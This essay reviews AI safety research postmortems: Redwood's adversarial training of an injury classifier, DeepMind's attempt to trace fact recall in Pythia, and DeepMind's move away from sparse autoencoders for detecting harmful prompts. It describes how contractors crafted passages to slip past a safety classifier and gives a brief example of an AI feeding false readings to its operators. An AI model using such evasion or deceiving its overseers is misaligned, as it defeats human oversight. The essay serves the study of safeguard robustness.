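Redwood's postmortem followed in September 2022. It began by describing success as a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. In the team's view, this would have been the first demonstration of a neural network avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extreme reliability. Building it would presumably have required new techniques, which the team could then have removed one at a time to learn which ones mattered. Redwood wrote that the project had fallen "well short" of this and had produced much less progress on alignment than it had hoped.

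Redwood acknowledged that random sampling still turned up failures and that adversarial training had neither made them rarer nor eliminated blatant ones. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent around 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and found a passage in which a couple talk quietly in a garden and then "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave this passage a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to get through.

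A reader tried the passage on GPT-3, which spotted the death once asked to go through the text sentence by sentence. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising because the researcher had built the passage to fool one particular classifier, and that the fair test was how quickly someone with the same tools could find a failure in GPT-3.

Redwood held some of the tool-assisted rewrites out of training. It reported that with an ordinary cut-off of 50% in place of the strict threshold, the classifier rated more than 99% of these held-out rewrites harmless, although labellers had called 79% of the rewrites in the training set injurious. The team attributed this to its models being too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

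The paper gives a lower figure for the training set, 62%, and 67% for the held-out rewrites. In training, Redwood treated snippets that labellers marked "Unsure" as injurious, which might explain the gap, but neither account gives a reason for it. The conclusion holds with any of these numbers, because a classifier that had learned to recognise the rewrites would have flagged well over half of them.

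The doubling may therefore reflect small changes in the classifier's scores. The strict threshold was about 0.2%, so a sentence whose score rose from 0.1% to 1% would go from accepted to rejected, even though the classifier still rated it almost certainly harmless. Training had apparently raised the scores of the rewrites slightly without getting the classifier to recognize that they described injuries.

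The postmortem was more positive about the rewriting tool. Redwood wrote that the tool had made contractors twice as fast at finding weak failures, which rounds the paper's figures up slightly, and believed the advantage was much larger for blatant ones. The garden passage had taken several rounds of replacing most of the words with the best substitutes on the list, which would have been painstaking by hand. Redwood had not measured which parts of the tool helped.

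### Three remedies

In the postmortem, Redwood proposed three changes, which it labelled informed speculation. The first was to train on the most blatant failures. Redwood had told its contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote borderline passages. A typical one hinted that somebody had slit another character's throat the day before. Labellers disagreed on 10% of the adversarial snippets in the tests and only 0.4% of the ordinary ones, which supports this diagnosis. Redwood did not blame the contractors and thought it should have rewarded them for more blatant failures.

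The team also wanted to update the classifier much more often. It had done so only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so contractors could keep using any trick that worked. Retraining after every small batch would have blocked each trick and forced them to look for new ones.

Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, without becoming more reliable on anything else. The paper's experiments cannot settle this, because the training data included both kinds of attack used in the final tests, those the contractors wrote with the tool and those they wrote without it. A fairer test would have used a kind of attack absent from the training data. The garden passage came fairly close to being one, because it was much more blatant than the contractors' usual attacks.

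The last proposal was to choose a task on which only a capable model could fail. The classifier could miss an injury because it did not understand the sentence, so a larger model would have improved the scores without revealing much about alignment. The catastrophes that worried Redwood require skill. For example, a system that hacks its own data centre and feeds false readings to the operators has to understand what it is doing, so by this argument it should also be able to understand that it must not do it.

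Redwood suggested two adjustments to get closer to this. It could count only injuries that the sentence described vividly, and it could train the generator instead of filtering its output. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could not describe an injury vividly, and a generator capable of doing so should be able to learn not to. Ziegler told Filan that he would also have used two definitions, a narrow one for judging the system and a broader one for training it, to leave a margin of safety between them. Redwood had judged its classifier on the broad definition, including snippets that people found ambiguous.

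These last suggestions would reverse two of the project's decisions. The 2021 plan included training the generator, a step Redwood later dropped. The plan also excluded injuries that the model did not understand, an early attempt to separate confusion from bad intent. Redwood conceded in the announcement that nobody knew quite how to define that exclusion, and a narrower definition of injury from the start would have avoided the problem.

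### Why Redwood did not call it a negative result

The researchers wrote in the postmortem that the project had not demonstrated a negative result, because poor training choices could explain the outcome. They took the outcome as evidence that robustness is not easy to achieve in a hard setting "while making lots of mistakes", but as little evidence about whether better execution on a more manageable task would succeed.

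This is a reasonable reading of the evidence. The classifier was small, had few adversarial examples, most of them borderline, and had hardly any chances to learn from one round before the next. A failure without these limitations would have been much more informative.

But researchers can find some choice to blame after any disappointing experiment. The postmortem would have been more convincing if Redwood had rerun even one part of the project with a single fix, for instance by paying contractors for blatant examples and checking whether the garden passage still got past the classifier. Redwood could also have stated what result would make it give up on adversarial training. Instead, it wrote that it was still excited about the method and considered it one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophes.

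The researchers also acknowledged that the tone of their first post, published in May, had been too positive, and they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. They added a note saying so at the top of that post, with a link to the later one. They thanked Habryka, whose question had exposed the gap, and others for detailed comments on a draft.

A later reviewer on the forum called the classifier a reasonable project and praised the postmortem for not insisting on a positive framing. The reviewer was glad to see people who had overstated something say "oops" and move on, and had the impression that Redwood had learned a lot from the episode and had not made a similar error since.

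### Criticism of how Redwood ran the project

Other readers questioned the project's design, some long before the results were in. In 2021 one suggested looking for the generator's internal representation of violence and using it to produce a wide variety of violent passages with little effort. If the generator had no such representation, the reader added, it was probably too stupid to stand in for a dangerous AI. Redwood answered that passages found this way would be the easy ones. It wanted cases that the model did not represent as violence, such as a parent running across a room and dropping a baby. Redwood's answer holds up for finding the classifier's mistakes, but the reader's doubt about the generator's intelligence anticipated the complaint in the postmortem that the classifier failed mainly because it did not understand the passages.

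Readers also argued at length about which snippets to label. Redwood preferred those that the classifier barely accepted. If the system accepts only snippets that are at least 99% likely to be safe, one rated 99.1% safe is nine times as likely to be a mistake as one rated 99.9% safe. A critic thought that labeling snippets rated 50% safe would teach the classifier more about injuries in general. Another reader replied that correcting the rating of such a snippet changes no decision, because the system rejects it anyway. Redwood tested a related idea by training classifiers with formulas that put more weight on decisions near the threshold, and Ziegler and colleagues found that these classifiers behaved much like the others.

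Another suggestion was to choose a task in which wrongly rejecting a harmless output also matters. Researchers could not then rely mainly on a strict threshold to avoid failures, so failures would be common enough to count and to show whether a technique helped. The team agreed that this might have been wise, but noted that the classifiers had differed little in tests at looser thresholds. For its next projects, it preferred to develop ways of finding even extremely rare failures.

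The criticism about measurement seems to me the strongest, because the project spent much of its effort on a technique whose effect on ordinary stories it had no good way to detect. Redwood labelled 100,033 snippets at least twice but ended up comparing two mistakes with three. It could have roughly estimated in advance how many failures to expect at its threshold, which would have shown how little the test could reveal.

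One reader of the postmortem asked why Redwood had ended the project if the team had so many ideas for fixing it. Redwood replied that it could learn faster from simpler tasks, and that changing the definition of injury and training the generator would have meant starting almost from scratch. The reply is fair, but it also shows how the early choices had limited the project. Redwood found the flaw in its generator within weeks but kept the generator because of the data it had already collected. By the end, changing the task would also have meant discarding most of the earlier work.

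### Simpler tasks and other research

The team continued adversarial training on tasks that a computer could check. It no longer needed contractors and could test ideas much faster than before, when results had taken weeks. The new tasks kept the two features that Redwood considered essential: a specific kind of behaviour that the model must never show, and attackers who could use any input. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of attack work well, how to verify that a model is robust, and what to do once their attacks stop succeeding. They expected that many of the answers would not carry over neatly to more powerful systems.

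Changing the task directly addressed the slow feedback. It did less to test the diagnosis, because a task that a program can check has no borderline injuries and no contractors with the wrong incentives. When the team stopped working on the injury classifier, the three remedies were still informed guesses about how to improve it.

Redwood later put much of its effort into interpretability, and then into studying how developers can safely use AI systems they do not trust.

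## Google DeepMind's attempt to trace how a model recalls facts

Given the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable language model continues with "basketball". In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), five posts on its attempt to explain how one model does this, down to the level of single neurons. The team found where in the model the sport appears, but not how the neurons produce it. It came to suspect that its question had no good answer, whereas Redwood had blamed its own training choices for its classifier's failures.

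### Why athletes

Typical language models split text into fragments called tokens and keep a list of numbers for each one. Each layer in a stack updates these lists and passes them to the next. Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, made up of thousands of neurons, processes each token's list separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, and its output stays close to zero unless that sum is high enough.

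Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts, which researchers call superposition. Most interpretability work had relied on finding the few components that mattered for a task, but this helps little when thousands of neurons each contribute a bit. The team wanted to work through one such case in a real model.

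Facts looked like a promising subject because there are always more of them to learn, so training should reward a model for packing them tightly. Recognizing a name also requires some computation, since neither "Adam" nor "Smith" alone identifies Adam Smith when the training data also includes Adam Driver and Will Smith.

The team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task well for a large number of athletes. From several thousand candidates, the team kept the 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The model may have guessed some of these sports by luck. If it guessed at random among the three sports for 1,000 athletes it did not know, about 333 would look like known facts. The researchers chose the 50% threshold to reduce this problem.

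### What the team located

To find the components that mattered, Google DeepMind's researchers ran the model on one athlete and replaced a component's output with its output for an athlete from another sport. If replacing the output for Tim Duncan with the output for George Brett pushed the answer from basketball towards baseball, the component was carrying information about the sport.

The Google DeepMind team found that recall takes three steps. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token, so that the list of numbers for "Jordan" also reflects "Michael". The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this list into one from which a weighted sum can extract the sport. Much later, a few attention components, mainly one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the sentence. The model looks up the sport whenever it processes the name, even if nothing in the text has mentioned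 sport.

To test what recall depended on, the researchers then replaced the later layers with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's internal numbers. Accuracy on the chosen athletes fell from 100% to 98%. It fell further when they also removed the text before the name and switched off attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was then 94% if the calculation ran through enough layers and 85% if it stopped at layer 6.

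This left five MLPs with about 50,000 neurons. These neurons clearly account for most of the model's ability to recall athletes' sports, since guessing would be right only a third of the time, but even a perfect account of them would miss some athletes. The result was definite enough for others to reuse. A software library for studying circuits includes this circuit, and its page *sports players official* offers a version for reproducing the team's probing results.

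### Two guesses about the lookup

The simplest guess was that individual neurons detect full names. A neuron could add 1 if the first name is Michael and 1 if the surname is Jordan, subtract 1, and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It would give 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. The researchers supposed that each neuron covers many athletes and each athlete has many neurons, since one neuron per athlete would not be superposition. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to a Tim Jordan, but every neuron would cover a different set of athletes, so these false signals would average out while the correct ones added up. The team called this single-step detokenization.

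The guess implied that the five MLPs worked side by side, each reading the name directly. To test this, Google DeepMind's team cut the connections between pairs of MLPs, replacing what one passed to the other with an average. The model's predictions got noticeably worse, especially when the connection started in layer 2, so later layers were apparently building on earlier ones. The researchers noted that this refuted only the simplest form of the idea, since layer 2 might make the same fixed change to every name, and later layers might depend on that change.

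The same neurons should also have mattered for everything the model knew about a person, because it has to recognise the name whatever the question. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, disabled neurons one at a time, and measured how much this impaired recall of each fact. The effects on different facts were very weakly correlated. The only moderate correlation was between his draft year, 1984, and an Olympic year, 1992, which the researchers suspected was because both answers are years.

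Another test measured whether the neurons that feed the answer are the ones that combine the first and last names. The researchers took a neuron's output for Michael Jordan, subtracted its average output for other Michaels and for other Jordans, and added its average for names containing neither. A neuron that responds only to the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that adds up the two parts scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In the median case, neurons that combined the names and passed the result on directly accounted for only about 23% of the effect. The team did not want to rely too heavily on such a complicated experiment, but its result agrees with those of the other two.

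If later layers build on earlier ones, the earlier ones must be doing something useful, and the researchers thought they might be scrambling the names. Suppose a neuron gives each part of a name a score and responds when the total passes 10. If Michael scores 4, Jordan 7, Tim 6 and Duncan 5, then Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both get 11 and the neuron responds to both. Swapping the surnames leaves the combined total at 22, so at least one of the new names must also pass 10, as Tim Jordan does with 13. A model could avoid such mistakes by first turning each full name into a code unlike any other name's, then looking up that code. Programmers call this kind of scrambling hashing, and the team called its idea "hash and lookup".

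The probe identified the sport correctly about half the time before any of the five MLPs had run, then improved fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling would have hidden the sport until the lookup began, so the probe would have done no better than chance on the early layers and then improved suddenly. The model also produced larger outputs for known names than for unfamiliar ones as early as layer 1, although scrambling does not require knowing who anyone is.

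One result did favour hash and lookup. A layer that only added up the parts of a name would give the same average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between such averages on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no closer than the averages of unrelated names). Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4, which suggests that training made the layers better at scrambling.

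The strict version was false, but the team found a looser one extremely hard to refute. In this version, the early layers mostly scramble names but also pass on a little information about the sport. One attempt to refute it used a neuron in layer 5 that, given a baseball player and another athlete, responds more strongly to the baseball player about 89% of the time. To see whether the neuron recognised individuals, the researchers tried to remove from each athlete's numbers everything shared with the other athletes. The neuron still ranked the pairs correctly about 60% of the time, against 50% for chance. One author was excited by this before realising that the procedure could leave traces of a common baseball signal behind, which the co-author thought had been obvious all along. They published the experiment anyway, as a lesson for others.

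### Whether memorised facts have a simpler explanation

After refuting the strict forms of both guesses, the team asked what a successful explanation could have looked like. Interpretability researchers usually try to split a calculation into steps whose intermediate results mean something. This can work for an image classifier because many pictures contain edges, so a neuron that detects edges helps with all of them. By contrast, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The researchers called a task pure memorisation when knowing some examples does not help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is.

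In a pure memorisation task, no property that many athletes share can help predict the answer. If one did, the model could use it for athletes it had never seen, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. Intermediate results therefore have no general meaning that would explain the answer. A researcher can still describe a neuron exactly by listing its output for each athlete, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, but this only replaces the neuron with a table of inputs and outputs.

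The argument is nearly true by definition, so the important question is how well it fits the task. Recalling sports is not quite pure memorisation. The probe scored 50% on unprocessed names, which shows that names contain some clues to the sport, and the team thought a name's cultural origin might be one. It compared such cases to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but people have to memorise "children". Researchers might be able to explain the rules of thumb even if they couldn't explain the exceptions. The clues seem too weak to matter much here, however, because the model did far better than the clues alone would allow.

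The argument also doesn't rule out an orderly lookup without meaningful intermediate results. For example, each neuron might contribute a weak, independent guess, with the model adding up the guesses. The team accepted that this was possible but saw no efficient way to search through such ideas. Refuting one hypothesis leaves similar ones open, and these are often harder to test.

### The decision to stop and the advice to others

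Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "essentially given up" after six to seven months of full-time work. They suspected that the lookup might be fundamentally uninterpretable, but they were nowhere near ruling out an explanation. They took the result as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering an entire model. They did not become much more pessimistic about whether interpretability is useful for alignment, because they expected most of the computation relevant to alignment to happen in later layers.

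The team advised other researchers to treat the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a bundle of facts, and to study how the model represents and uses those facts. Researchers already treat the table that gives each token its starting numbers in much the same way. The team also recommended linear probes, which it had used to find where an athlete's sport became readable and so which layers it could ignore.

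Treating the layers as a black box has drawbacks, some of which the team pointed out. Without knowing how the layers work, researchers may struggle to confirm that they have found everything the layers add. The layers may also use more of the text than a name. When the team cut ordinary text down to its last few tokens in a separate test, the numbers in early layers changed less than those in later layers, but they did change. The team had studied only athletes' sports in detail, and it warned that facts requiring several steps of reasoning might work differently. It invited other researchers to challenge its advice by finding practical tasks that do require an understanding of computation in superposition.

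### An inexplicable target or an inadequate method

The team's main claim about its failure was that what it was studying may have no explanation worth finding. Its experiments support that claim less strongly than its reasoning does. The experiments refuted strict versions of two of many possible hypotheses, and Nanda called those two idiosyncratic to his own gut feeling about what might be going on. The researchers had also deliberately chosen facts without much structure, so the reason they later gave for not being surprised was already available when they started.

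The team also had only 1,500 facts with which to explain 50,000 neurons, and admitted that very different explanations could fit so few examples equally well. The best response to this concern comes from small networks that the team trained to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. The researchers knew all the data for these networks and could generate as much as they liked, yet they found the networks no easier to interpret.

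The fourth post omits these experiments. The authors explained in private correspondence that they had left them out because the results were uniformly negative. That is a poor reason in an account of a failure, since these results could best have shown whether the target was inexplicable or there was too little data.

The team also had not tried sparse autoencoders, which became popular after it had done most of the work. It said it would probably use them if it started again, but expected them to show which concepts a layer represents, not how the neurons compute them. Another commenter proposed retraining the model to change one athlete's sport and looking at which weights moved. Nanda replied that training might leave the old fact in place and add a stronger new one. These doubts about untried methods are sensible, but they do not show that the model's recall of facts cannot be explained.

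Lack of time is the least convincing explanation, because Nanda wrote in the LessWrong Review that the project had taken much longer than it should have. He still thought it had been a good idea when it began, but he considered the results fairly negative and said they had helped to turn him away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team then worked on sparse autoencoders and changed its approach again in 2025.

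## Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it had not tried in its earlier attempt to trace how a model recalls facts. An SAE rewrites a model's internal numbers as a short list of items that researchers hope to recognise as concepts. In March 2025 the team published a test in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool, and announced that it would move its effort elsewhere. The team doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had over-invested in them, though it did not call them useless.

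### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Because of superposition, the patterns that stand for different concepts, such as "basketball", overlap in this list. An SAE is a small network meant to separate them. Its dictionary contains patterns as long as the list, and has many more patterns than the list has numbers.

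For each token, the first half of the SAE computes which entries to switch on and how strongly. The second half multiplies each of those entries by its strength and adds the results, and the sum should be close to the original activations. Researchers call an entry together with its switch a "latent".

Nobody tells the SAE which patterns to learn. Training adjusts the dictionary and the switches to make this quantity as small as possible:

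loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active latents

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and researchers choose λ to set how much it adds for each active latent. Some SAEs penalise the strength of the active latents instead of their number.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the dictionary has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild (3, 4) exactly, either as 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 0.5, using two latents gives a loss of 1 and using one gives a loss of 0.5, so training favours the single latent. If activations like (3, 4) appear mainly in text about basketball, that latent comes to represent basketball.

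The penalty also makes the SAE discard information. For the activations (3, 4.2), the closest reconstruction using only the last entry is (3.096, 4.128). Its error is 0.0144, which gives a loss of 0.5144, while an exact reconstruction with two latents would have a loss of 1. The SAE therefore uses the approximation and drops the small departure from the usual pattern, which might have been meaningful. With λ = 0.01, the exact reconstruction would have the lower loss, but more latents would be active on each token, making the result harder to interpret.

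Real SAEs are much larger. One that Google DeepMind released for its open model Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 latents, of which about 114 are active on an average token. Researchers find out what a latent stands for by looking at the texts that activate it, or by having another language model describe those texts.

### Why the field had invested in them

According to agarriga's post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, two teams, one of them at Anthropic, introduced SAEs as a tool for interpreting language models in 2023. Anthropic later released a version of its chatbot with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and the chatbot talked about the bridge constantly. The post attributes much of the enthusiasm for SAEs to Neel Nanda, who was mentoring many young researchers and leads the Google DeepMind team that later reassessed the method.

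After the March report came out, Nanda listed the original hopes for SAEs. Researchers wanted them to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, to represent each one crisply, and ideally to completely break down a model's activations. An exhaustive list of a model's concepts would have made many other problems easier. For example, developers could have searched it for signs that the model was deceiving them.

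Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers could not check an SAE's dictionary against it. They mostly compared designs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. The team later conceded that it had not known how to interpret this measure, since no SAE was likely to reach zero error and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error made possible.

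Interpretability scores can also be misleading. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, of which 9,000 each detect one rare pair of words and the other 1,000 account for nearly all activations but are uninterpretable. This SAE would score 90% on an average over all latents. The team recommended also weighting each latent by how often it is active, which would give this SAE a much lower score.

### The March 2025 experiment

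Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, tested SAEs on a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious problems, SAEs should already enable something that was hard to do without them. Ideally SAEs would beat a well-built baseline, but the team would also have been encouraged if SAEs came close while working in a different way.

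The researchers chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Other people cared about this task, success could be measured objectively, and the researchers thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. The correct label depended on what the user was asking for, regardless of whether the model would refuse.

The baseline was a linear probe that used a high weighted sum of the model's activations as a sign of harm. This probe is "dense" because it can use every activation. The researchers compared it with probes that could use only one SAE latent or a small set of 2 to 50. All the probes were based on activations from layer 20, which had given the most reliable results.

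The researchers expected the dense probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, because it learns from labels and an SAE does not. But with so many inputs, it might also fit accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe using only a few meaningful latents would be less able to do so, and might work better on new kinds of prompt.

To test this, the researchers used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which came from other datasets and differed in kind from the training data. Some harmful prompts included wording meant to disguise their purpose or get around the model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something innocuous, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution set had different disguises and harmless instructions from the training set, and where the disguises varied in strength,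 the researchers used the weaker ones for training.

The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| What the probe used | Prompts like those in training | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations (dense probe) | 1.0 | 0.999 |
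| The activations as rebuilt by the SAE | Within 0.003 of the dense probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the dense probe |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training examples | Below the dense probe, though sometimes close after extra training |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |

The researchers had predicted that a small group of latents would outperform the dense probe on new prompts. Instead, the latents could match the probe on familiar prompts but did worse on new ones.

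The probe on rebuilt activations helps to explain why. It was also dense, so its only disadvantage was the information the SAE had discarded. The drop of 0.05 means that it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about once in 20 comparisons, compared with at most about once in 1,000 for the original probe. In the two-number example, a probe with weights 0.8 and −0.6 gives (3, 4) a total of 0 and (3, 4.2) a total of −0.12. After the SAE has rewritten both lists as multiples of (0.6, 0.8), both totals are 0 and the probe can no longer tell them apart.

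Because the linear probe baseline scored 0.999, the experiment could show that SAEs were worse than linear probes or as good, but it could hardly show that they were better. The researchers were surprised that the probe did so well on a task that had looked complicated. They concluded that developers could already use linear probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

### Giving SAEs a fairer chance

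The researchers found the early results disappointing and looked for a flaw in their SAEs before concluding that the method was at fault. The company's 2024 release, Gemma Scope, included SAEs for the chat model, but these had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts. The training data included no conversations with the model, so the SAEs might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat.

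Smith and colleagues tried training new SAEs entirely on chat data and finetuning existing ones on it. Both approaches helped, and on single latents finetuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. They then tried starting from different versions of the SAEs, resetting some latents at random in case the old latents had no spare capacity for new concepts, and adding the prompts used to train the probes. None of these changes made a clear difference, though they acknowledged that their setup might have been too noisy to reveal one.

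These attempts make the negative result more convincing because Google DeepMind's team tested its main suspicion and found that it explained only part of the gap. Redwood, by contrast, had listed its suspected mistakes without rerunning its classifier project to check any of them.

### The accidental patterns that SAEs exposed

SAEs helped the researchers prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Every harmful prompt in the original data was an instruction, while some harmless ones were questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions without learning anything about harm. The researchers also found formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them.

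Removing the patterns also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned them and then done worse on new prompts. The final comparison therefore leaves out SAEs' contribution to improving the data on which the dense probe succeeded. The researchers doubted they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, without reading through the data. But they noted that other researchers had found similar patterns by running a linear probe over a large collection of text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

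### Why the sparse probes lost

Smith and colleagues could not settle on one explanation for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may depend partly on the judgment of whoever labelled the prompts. In either case, even a perfect SAE would give a poor sparse probe. Alternatively, the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or they may have represented accidental patterns as clearly as the real signs of harm, so that a sparse probe was no more likely to use the real ones.

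These explanations lead to different advice. Better training might fix a badly learned concept, but it would not help if no small set of concepts matches what people mean by harm. The researchers guessed that several of these problems were present at once, and said they were now much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data.

### What the team decided, and on what evidence

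The experiment covered one task and mainly one layer of one model, and the researchers said it would not have been enough to justify the team's much broader decision. They deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, such as work on better designs, but kept SAEs as a tool. They planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how models change during training.

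They cited several other pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| A parallel study of probing on 113 datasets | SAE probes seldom beat simpler methods |
| A study of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model | SAEs worked less well than existing methods |
| A study of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations | SAEs again gave negative results |
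| Apollo Research's attempt to detect deceptive behaviour | Linear probes did better than SAE probes |
| Known flaws in the latents | Some concepts are missing, and some latents stay off when they should switch on |
| The few clear successes | Most involved narrow or artificial tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code |

One of the flaws, which researchers call feature absorption, results from the sparsity penalty. If an SAE has a latent for animals and another for dogs, it can reduce the penalty by activating only the dog latent when a dog appears. A researcher who relies on the animal latent to find every mention of an animal will then miss the dogs.

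The researchers said they might return to sparse autoencoders if the field made significant progress on the main problems or if a particularly important and tractable question came up. They found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and they praised a new design that seemed to reduce absorption. Their conditions for returning are more specific than Redwood's statement that it remained excited about adversarial training, but they are not measurable.

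### The parallel study of 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was the largest piece of outside evidence, but it was not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both it and the March report. Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the report, had co-written the study of unlearning. Apollo Research's result carries extra weight because it came from a different organisation.

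Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five standard methods. Their tasks ranged from recognising the sport an athlete plays to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. This prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data as an improvement.

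With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs brought no meaningful improvement on average when the researchers supplied few examples or made one of the two classes rare. They also did no better than ordinary linear probes when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some examples.

On eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data, the ordinary linear probe usually did better. One task was to recognise English sentences that contained the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent had apparently learned the English phrase, and it did not respond to the French one at all. An interpretable latent can therefore be narrower than the name researchers give it.

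Anthropic's researchers had earlier reported that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes could use every token in a prompt, not only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes do the same, the probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline also had a good way to use the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

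The researchers also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than a year of work on reconstruction error had not clearly improved SAEs for probing.

The paper included one result in the SAEs' favour. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their vote contradicted about a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than the linear probe. But the probe could also identify the suspicious labels, so the SAE was not needed to find them.

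Kantamneni and colleagues did not present their paper as a general judgment of SAEs. They noted that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a list of a model's true concepts might improve probes only slightly.

### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made the same point more forcefully. He argued that the sparse probing experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or break activations down completely. In his view, even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce probes that generalise better than dense ones. He thought the idea behind the experiment could have been true, but it was not specific to SAEs and he saw no strong reason to have expected it.

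Marks still valued the experiment, but he thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from it and had chosen a task on which interpretability never had much chance of helping. He also argued that when a method outside interpretability beats an SAE, researchers should become less hopeful about interpretability as a whole. He counted linear probes as a method outside interpretability when people use them only to classify, without studying the pattern the probes have found.

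Nanda replied that he had changed his mind so drastically because of several failed attempts at downstream tasks, the growing list of flaws in SAEs, and how contrived the successes looked, not because of one experiment. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. He said his team disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved, but he still counted it against SAEs because he cared about detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly worse than the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

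Marks is right about the sparse probes, and the March report nearly concedes the point. But his objection does not cover the probe that used the SAE's reconstructed activations. That probe was not limited to a few latents, yet it did worse on new prompts than the same kind of probe on the original activations. If the SAE had left nothing out, there would have been no gap. This is only modest evidence, since researchers already knew that SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, but it shows that what they leave out can matter for a practical task.

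Nanda's broader argument is also reasonable, but it makes the decision harder to check, because no single result was decisive and the team never said how much each one counted. A reader who doubts the probing experiment cannot tell whether the team would have reached the same conclusion without it.

Another commenter suggested that a better experiment would be to predict something the model itself does, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. This would test whether SAEs find the concepts that the model uses. The model's concept of harm may overlap heavily with the one in the researchers' labels without matching it exactly. In that case, a good SAE would find the model's concept and score worse than a probe trained on the researchers' labels.

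In the same discussion, Conmy agreed with most of what Marks had written and said he had become less hopeful about interpretability in general. Since the project's first experiments, he had worked mostly on other uses of models' internals and on evaluating models. A further reply compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way of grouping data without labels. It described SAEs as useful for a first look but prone to drawing boundaries in odd places, and suggested switching to a method that uses labels once a researcher has a definite hypothesis.

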